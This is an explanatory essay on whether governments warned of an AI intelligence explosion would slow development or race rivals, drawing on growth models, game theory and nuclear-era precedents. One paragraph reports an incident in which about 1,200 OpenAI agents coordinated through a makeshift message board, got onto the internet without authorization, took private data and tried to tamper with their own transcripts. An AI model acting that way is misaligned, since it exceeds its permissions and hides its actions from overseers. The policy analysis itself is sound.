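# Would governments slow AI down or speed it up if warned of an intelligence explosion?

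## What the warning would say and what governments could do with it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of advances arrive within months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in the 1960s, reasoning that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer machine, which could do the same again. The idea was a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 the leading AI companies were using their models to do a good part of their research, and some were publishing figures on how much.

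Governments can order an AI company to stop, or help it move faster by providing money, land, electricity and secrecy. Many plans for advanced AI rely on governments to slow development once warned of runaway progress. Other observers expect national security officials to take over the leading projects, fund them, or race a rival state. The response would depend largely on the content of the warning.

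### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism to policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They focus on improvements to software (algorithms, data, code and training methods) with a roughly constant stock of chips. New chips and factories take years to build, but an improved model can be used for further research almost immediately.

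The loop starts when AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. The first increase alone could be very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one research benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The calculation assumes AI systems that match human experts at research and cost no more to run than today's models, which nobody has built yet.

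A bigger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists capture the balance in a quantity called the returns to research effort, written r. If doubling the research effort doubles the quality of the software, r is 1; if it quadruples the quality, r is 2. Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research labor, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate climbs only if λ is larger than β, which is to say if r = λ/β is above 1. Below 1, each round of improvement yields less than the round before and progress fades. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate. Above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there, and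 physical limits must eventually pull r back down.

The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares the growth in published papers with the pace of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, with the average values of λ and β, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling took four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

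These inputs are uncertain. Two of the three 90% credible intervals extend well below 1 (to 0.73 and 0.38), and the third starts just above it. Ho and Whitfill also note that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor. If computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, adding AI researchers without adding chips helps much less. The effective returns shrink to a third of their original size, and all their estimates fall below 1. AI would then still speed up research, but there would be no explosion. The evidence makes an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but it is far from strong enough to forecast one.

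The frictions that Chan and colleagues list are scarce computing power and data, diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the last of these more weight than most earlier models did. Ord shows that the growth curve cannot approach a vertical line unless the time needed for each cycle of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential with a fixed cycle time, but a slow cycle would give governments some months to act between one generation of models and the next.

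Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But code and agent hours are inputs and may overstate the effect on progress. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large remaining gaps in AI's judgment in choosing goals. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

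### What would count as a warning

A warning is any signal to a government that an intelligence explosion is near or under way. Governments could receive four kinds of warning, which differ in how much they prove and who they make look dangerous.

The most direct kind of warning is a measurement. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). METR had also just spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed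 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

An official would find these numbers hard to rely on. The estimate of "twice the pace" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses company data to argue that extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate by a factor of 33 the length of task that models reliably finish in real work at OpenAI.

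Setting thresholds in advance does not remove the difficulty either. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

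More data might help less than hoped. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with company researchers, officials and forecasters. Participants who expected an explosion could explain away a bottleneck as a tooling problem that would soon be solved, while those who expected a plateau could explain away rapid automation as confined to the easy tasks. So when a government receives a measurement, it may well also hear a respectable expert dispute what it means.

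Incidents are easier to grasp than growth models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, took private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Such an incident is evidence about how well developers can control AI, but only indirect evidence about how fast AI is progressing. A government could respond by tightening security without addressing the feedback loop.

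Experts can explain what numbers and incidents mean, and their testimony carries the most weight when it goes against their commercial interests. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, along with Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

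Spies, intercepted messages or satellite images could also indicate that a foreign developer has automated its research and is pulling ahead. This would probably be the least certain kind of warning. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it. If a government can miss that in its own country, it can also miss it abroad, or conclude that it is happening when it isn't. Unlike the other signals, which concern the technology or a domestic company, this one concerns an adversary.

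### What a government could do

The simplest response is inaction, which includes commissioning studies and waiting for clearer evidence. Companies would then set the pace of AI development, which may be rising if a feedback loop is under way.

Access restriction limits who may use a model but lets its developer keep building stronger ones. A government might bar foreign customers, or reserve a model that is good at breaking into computers for vetted defenders. This can reduce misuse but does little about an intelligence explosion, because the users who matter for that are the developer's own researchers, who generally get the model first.

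Development restraint slows or stops the building of more capable AI. Chan and colleagues suggest allowing further development only with adequate safety measures, limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers. Ord's list includes enforced pauses at set capability levels and bans on some approaches to self-improvement.

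Whether such rules slow AI development depends on their details. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to higher-security environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power going to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59%, but OpenAI's researchers offset about 85% of the decline by moving computing power to other models. This was one company's internal rule over a single week, but a government that restricted one model and not the developer's total effort could see a similar result.

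State takeover means government direction of private AI development, from binding contracts to full nationalization. Officials could take charge of a project to halt it or to speed it up, so a takeover does not by itself imply faster or slower development. Acceleration covers steps meant to speed up development: funding, deregulation, priority access to chips and electricity, or a state-run project.

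A government can do several of these at once. Suppose it lets only a few approved agencies and firms use a new model, and in the same month pays for the data center that will train the model's successor. The access restriction may look like a crackdown, but the two steps together push towards faster development, with fewer people able to see the results.

### Restraint or a race

The case for expecting restraint can rest on self-interest, without assuming an unusually wise or generous government. States protect their control over territory and force more than almost anything else, and an intelligence explosion threatens that control whoever sets it off. The danger might come from AI systems that nobody can correct, or from a company whose systems out-think the agencies that oversee it. A country gains nothing by being first to build AI it cannot control.

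Officials would also have less time than usual to make decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster: the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. Leaders who understood that they faced decisions at that speed would have good reason to slow the process while they still could, because a pause can be lifted if the fear proves mistaken, while a loss of control may be permanent. The industry is also not united against the idea. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has written that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

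People who expect a race start from the same mechanism and focus on the gap between the leader and everyone else. If progress runs at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Ord thinks such a widening gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues note that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect might tempt its rivals to act preemptively. A government that took this seriously would see coming second as a threat to its survival and would want to move fast and quietly.

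A government that expects a race may keep racing even if it fears losing control of AI. If it slows its own developers and cannot verify that its rival has done the same, people it trusts less may still build the dangerous system. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company thinks a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads, and therefore wants a mechanism that several laboratories in several countries could verify. Until one exists, officials who expect a race can argue that even a government frightened of the technology is safer reaching it first. They would add that loss of control is still a conjecture about future machines, while the rival already exists and has a budget and a weapons program.

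## Why the same warning can push a government either way

Two officials who fully accept the same warning can still recommend opposite policies if they disagree about what the rival will do or how bad it would be to come second. Game theorists have built models to work out how much each belief matters, and most of the models start from the security dilemma and the idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

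### The security dilemma and the decisive lead

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a matching response. Neither side has to want a fight. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon note in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people.)

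AI fits this description closely. A model that a government trains to find security holes in its own power grid could also find holes in a rival's, and the rival's planners have to allow for that. AI capability is also harder to measure than a stock of planes or missiles. Tests of it are imprecise, so the two sides will probably disagree about who is ahead, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

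An ordinary security dilemma may end in an expensive standoff. The dilemma becomes more dangerous if one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination."

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong explained how an intelligence explosion might produce such a lead. Normally a state that is slightly behind can deter a stronger one with older weapons, including nuclear ones. During an intelligence explosion, the gap could widen so fast that the leader would have a much better chance of safely disarming a nuclear-armed rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but in an intelligence explosion a state that was behind by far less time might never catch up.

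Shulman and Armstrong thought that states would therefore have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because merely developing AI exposes everyone to an accident or to domination. They also thought control would be harder, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and a state that cheated successfully might become strong enough to ignore any punishment.

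A lead in AI might not be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that an AI system might dominate rivals 15 levels of capability behind it without dominating those one level behind. Rivals could also steal the leading model or sabotage the data centers that run it. If the leading state lost control of its AI, no government would hold the advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents.

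These are good reasons to doubt that coming first guarantees dominance, but they are less useful for predicting what governments will do. A government acts on what it believes, and it may not accept even a modest chance of permanent subordination.

### What rivals' knowledge does to risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful several teams would be when competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

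A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

A Nash equilibrium in this model is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Greater enmity makes the equilibrium more dangerous, while a higher μ makes it safer because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less. Surprisingly, more information can increase the danger. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows every capability.

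A leader who can see a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay in front. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% when everything is public and 78% when each team knows only about itself.

By this logic, an intelligence report that a rival is close behind is a particularly dangerous warning. A measurement showing that AI research is speeding up should do less harm if it doesn't rank the competitors. But the model covers only how carefully teams race. In it, teams cannot agree to stop, and a disaster is never worse for them than the victory of a rival they hate. Later models drop both assumptions.

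### Whether racing is always the better choice

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a simple version of this argument, in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with a multiplier for how intense the rivalry is. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every state races.

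That conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula leaves out the harm from losing control of AI. The paper justifies this with the familiar argument that defeat is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is a later one. A credible warning of an intelligence explosion would undercut that argument, because it would mean the danger from misaligned AI is closer too.

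Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise it in three steps to include the omitted downside. The numbers in their tables, combined here, show only how a state ranks the outcomes.

| Outcome for the state | Advocates' view | Risks of haste added | Decisive advantage in doubt | Gains from cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
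| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument for placing a lower value on a mutual race is that haste increases several largely independent dangers: AI takeover, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Better technical methods for aligning AI directly address only takeover. Racing also makes those methods harder to develop, because if new models arrive twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation. A test showing that a model is dangerous is also of little use to a state that feels unable to stop.

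The next revision reflects their doubts about decisive advantage, and the last reflects what the two sides could gain from cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. The game is then a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back if the other holds back and by racing if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a trust dilemma. It argues that anyone who believes both that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous for its participants.

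Only the last revision in the table, the gains from cooperation, makes restraint clearly better than racing. Making a mutual race worse leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, because racing is still the better reply to either choice by the rival. Doubts about decisive advantage make racing alone only as good as mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, but a state still never does worse by racing. Their case needs the gains from cooperation, so it depends on whether rivals can verify or enforce restraint.

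They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too.

### How much danger it takes

Abraham and colleagues, who work at the research organization RAND, reduce the choice to a single comparison. Let A be the value of developing AGI first, B the value of coming second, and c the cost to everyone of hurried development. Let x be the chance that a cautious state still beats a hurried one. Racing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

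(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a state gains by speeding up while its rival does not. If c is larger than that gain, mutual caution becomes stable, but a mutual race is stable too, because a state will still speed up if it expects its rival to.

A warning can raise both sides of this inequality. If officials conclude that the prize and the danger are both twice as large as they had thought, the comparison stays the same.

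The RAND paper also models a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both states earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. While AGI looks distant, those returns largely determine what each state does. As it gets closer, the choice comes to depend instead on how the prize compares with the danger. News that AGI is near therefore gives more weight to whichever of the two was already larger. It could make a state that mainly fears its rival more determined to race, and a state that mainly fears the technology more willing to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

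Even a fairly low risk of losing control can stop the AI race from being a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, calculates the threshold for a simple case. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passes 10%.

A catastrophe has to be much worse to justify a pause if the two sides don't trust each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas imply that a state should pause if the harm is more than about 1.6 times the value of winning, provided its rival pauses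 too. If the rival races, the harm has to be more than about 8.9 times that value.

If a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, a race is the only stable outcome. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both states pause regardless. In between, both would rather pause together, but each is afraid of pausing alone. Two governments could agree that a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory is good and still race because neither trusted the other. If one state is well ahead, it may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

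Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence of growing concern but weak evidence about the threshold, because a government can open an institute without giving up any of its lead.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A state values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, mutual restraint at 70 and loss of control at −200. If it races, it has a 70% chance of winning, provided nobody loses control. Before the warning, it puts the risk of losing control at 2% if it races and 1% if only its rival races. After the warning, it puts these risks at 30% and 20%.

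Before the warning, racing scores 0.98 × 70 − 0.02 × 200 = 64.6. The score for restraint depends on whether the rival races. If the rival is 80% likely to race, restraint has a 20% chance of scoring 70 and an 80% chance of leaving the state with the results of the rival's race, which average −2, for a total of 12.4. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| | Rival 80% likely to race | Rival 30% likely to race |
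|---|---|---|
| Before the warning: race | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Before the warning: hold back | 12.4 | 48.4 |
| After the warning: race | −11 | −11 |
| After the warning: hold back | −18 | 37 |

A government holds back in only one of the four situations, when it believes the danger is real and expects its rival to hold back too. If it believes the warning but distrusts its rival, it still races, even though it expects the race to leave it worse off than simply losing would.

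The warning does matter a great deal in this example. Before it, the state would hold back only if it thought the rival was less than about 7.5% likely to race. After it, that threshold rises to about 74%. So a government does not need to be sure that its rival will hold back, but it does need some reason to think it might. The example somewhat favors restraint, because it keeps the chance of winning at 0.7 even when the rival doesn't race.

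### The danger of war

The example puts numbers on defeat and loss of control, but leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues treat all three as the great risks of a race. They think a race would make war more likely, partly because it would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Fear of a shift in power adds to the risk of war, since states have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

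AI might help a state find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense good enough to stop a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Even if he is right, leaders who feared a disarming strike might be quicker to attack.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over research that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That restraint would weaken if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A clear warning could therefore make rivals more tempted to attack, which gives the leading state a reason to slow down but also to hide what it is doing.

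Some advocates of racing answer that the country in the lead would have time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China does not attack first and the US government cares about safety once it is ahead. They also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all.

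Their argument is mainly about what states ought to do. If they are right about how serious all three risks are, a well-informed government would avoid a race. But governments have often done things that scholars had told them were dangerous.

### Where the models could mislead

The models treat each state as a single decision-maker with settled preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government must also contend with domestic politics. An American president's party has to win the next election, and it may prefer the immediate benefits of an AI boom to protection against a disaster that might come later. Defense officials, whose job is to watch the rival, may weigh the same warning differently from a science adviser.

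Domestic groups also influence what a government believes about its rival. According to Rendall and colleagues, technology companies do much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race, and groups with inside information and something to gain from competition have exaggerated foreign threats before. In practice, interested parties would argue over the rival's chance of racing, which is simply given in the worked example.

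The payoffs are also guesses, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. In the worked example, a government that expects its rival to race chooses to race too if its own risk of losing control is 30%, but should hold back if that risk is 33% and everything else is the same. No expert can measure such a risk to within three percentage points. Most of the models also include only two options, whereas real governments can tighten security or restrict access while development continues. Officials who are unsure of the numbers may well prefer such a compromise.

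A warning may push a government to speed up by making winning look more valuable. Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that any government that takes the danger seriously will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Modeling partly supports this. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, a joint pause requires the expected harm from a catastrophe to be about 0.8 times that value. When the loser keeps nothing, the threshold rises to about 1.6 times.

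The worked example is just as sensitive to the value of winning. If the warning also doubles that value, from 100 to 200, racing scores 38 and restraint 37, even when the rival is only 30% likely to race. Advisers who stress how powerful the technology will be, hoping leaders will take its dangers seriously, could instead strengthen the case for racing.

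## What states did when warned about earlier decisive technologies

The scientists who first warned Washington about nuclear weapons wanted the government to move faster. Eight months after the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, Einstein (1939), in *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, told President Franklin Roosevelt that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Einstein, who wrote the letter with the physicist Leo Szilard, asked for a supply of uranium, money for experiments and someone to keep officials informed. He had little evidence of a rival German effort. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

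The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* says Roosevelt approved uranium research because he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have atomic bombs. The early effort was small. In October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, Roosevelt told the science administrator Vannevar Bush to work as quickly as possible but not to go beyond research and development. After the United States entered the war, fear of being behind Germany made the government's scientific work more urgent, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the project spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three.

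Germany was not ahead in developing an atomic bomb. According to *Are you really in a race*, an essay on arms races that began by mistake, Hitler decided against a full-scale program in June 1942, largely because a bomb would take three or four years and Germany needed the materials and labor for the war sooner. The Americans did not know this. They continued their own program after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

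Some of the project's scientists now asked for restraint. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. The scientists expected other countries to need eight to ten years to catch up. They proposed showing the weapon to the world's representatives in a desert or on a barren island, then seeking international control, perhaps by rationing uranium ore. They also argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay the start and lengthen its own lead.

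The US government used the atomic bomb on two cities. Its scientific panel, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, had considered a demonstration but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither the panel nor the officials it advised seriously considered the proposals for international control. Secretary of War Henry Stimson may never have seen Franck's report, according to the Nuclear Museum.

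In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons in the Baruch Plan, which failed. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied that episode and concluded that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

### The hydrogen bomb

The US decision to build the hydrogen bomb is the closest precedent for a government choosing how to respond to such a warning. Senior scientists advised restraint before the weapon existed, and President Truman had their reasons in writing.

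The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that nearly everyone in government was astonished, even though most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to take four or five years and they took four years and six weeks. Edward Teller and other physicists, with allies in Congress, wanted to answer with a "Super," a bomb perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons program, asked its scientific advisers what they thought.

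The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, judged that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted an unconditional promise not to build the bomb, because they believed its danger to mankind would "wholly outweigh" any military advantage. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join the pledge. They thought instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

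The committee argued that if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. The same report called for an intensified effort on atomic weapons for the battlefield and for studies of how to produce more bomb material.

Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told President Harry Truman that Soviet scientists could probably develop the hydrogen bomb about as quickly as American ones, and that the bomb had no apparent peaceful use. The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that publicly renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

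Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, describes how opinion in Washington then moved towards building the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for a crash program, but they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work and opposed renouncing it. Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, said that letting the Soviet Union get it first would invite national disaster. A State Department study found little reason to believe that Moscow would hold back. The scientific advisers never had a chance to answer the Joint Chiefs' critique of their report, because Truman treated the critique as confidential.

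On January 31, 1950, three senior officials recommended that Truman go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The meeting lasted less than ten minutes. Truman said that the United States should never use such weapons but that Soviet behavior left no choice but to make them. When David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected, Truman replied that a quiet study would have been possible if a senator had not made the matter public, but now there was too much excitement. In his public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military, but presents him as having little real doubt about the outcome.

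Truman's first order was mainly to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. Two days later, the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime project, was a Soviet spy. A Pentagon analysis raised the possibility that the Soviet Union was much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had believed, and the defense secretary asked for an all-out program. On March 10, Truman told the commission to prepare for production in quantity. The most alarming news about the Soviet Union came after the decision to proceed, and it led the government to go further.

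Truman was right about the Soviet Union, which York reports began a high-priority program at about the same time as the United States. But the advisers may have been right that coming second would do little harm. If the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had still tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1955, York argues, American scientists would probably have matched it within a few months, and the country would have had plenty of atomic bombs in the meantime. York adds that the first large American test, in 1952, showed Soviet scientists that a better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them clues to it. All this is hindsight, and York puts the chance that American restraint would have stopped the hydrogen bomb altogether at much less than even.

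### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union showed that it had powerful rockets when it launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and anyone with a radio could pick up the signal. A month later the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower, warned of a gap in long-range missiles and urged a large military build-up. *Are you really in a race* recounts that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had contributed to the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

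By then the United States had created NASA and a military research agency, spent heavily on scientific education and expanded its missile force. The essay suggests that the scare brought long-range missiles forward by about five years. That estimate seems too high, since the Air Force had made its first such missile a top priority well before Sputnik. Eisenhower also doubted the missile gap and turned down an expensive program of fallout shelters. Even so, the United States clearly sped up in response to a warning that was wrong.

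### Three cases of restraint

Fallout from nuclear tests harmed people in peacetime. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found that tests had left radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth, and in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from thousands of scientists calling for an end to all testing. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 then frightened the American and Soviet governments. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the air, in space and under water.

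The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not prohibit underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on a vigorous underground program, and the United States conducted well over half of its nuclear tests after signing. The treaty addressed the fallout that alarmed the public, but weapons development continued.

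President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The biologist Matthew Meselson had been telling officials that the weapons added nothing to American security and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. A government review found them slow and unpredictable, and the country already had a nuclear deterrent. Oppenheimer's committee had made a similar argument in 1949, that existing weapons were a sufficient answer to the hydrogen bomb, but this time the president accepted it.

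The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. *Are you really in a race* attributes this partly to a Soviet belief that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat, although the United States had destroyed its stocks. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow did not admit the cause until 1992.

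Scientists restricted research on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, before the US government did. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they replaced this voluntary pause with safety rules for most experiments. The government's part was modest. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the work it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents failed to happen.

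### What separates the cases

| Case | Military value, as leaders saw it | Rival believed to be building it | Visible harm beforehand | Ease of checking | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–42 | Very high | Yes, but mostly wrongly | None | Very hard | Faster |
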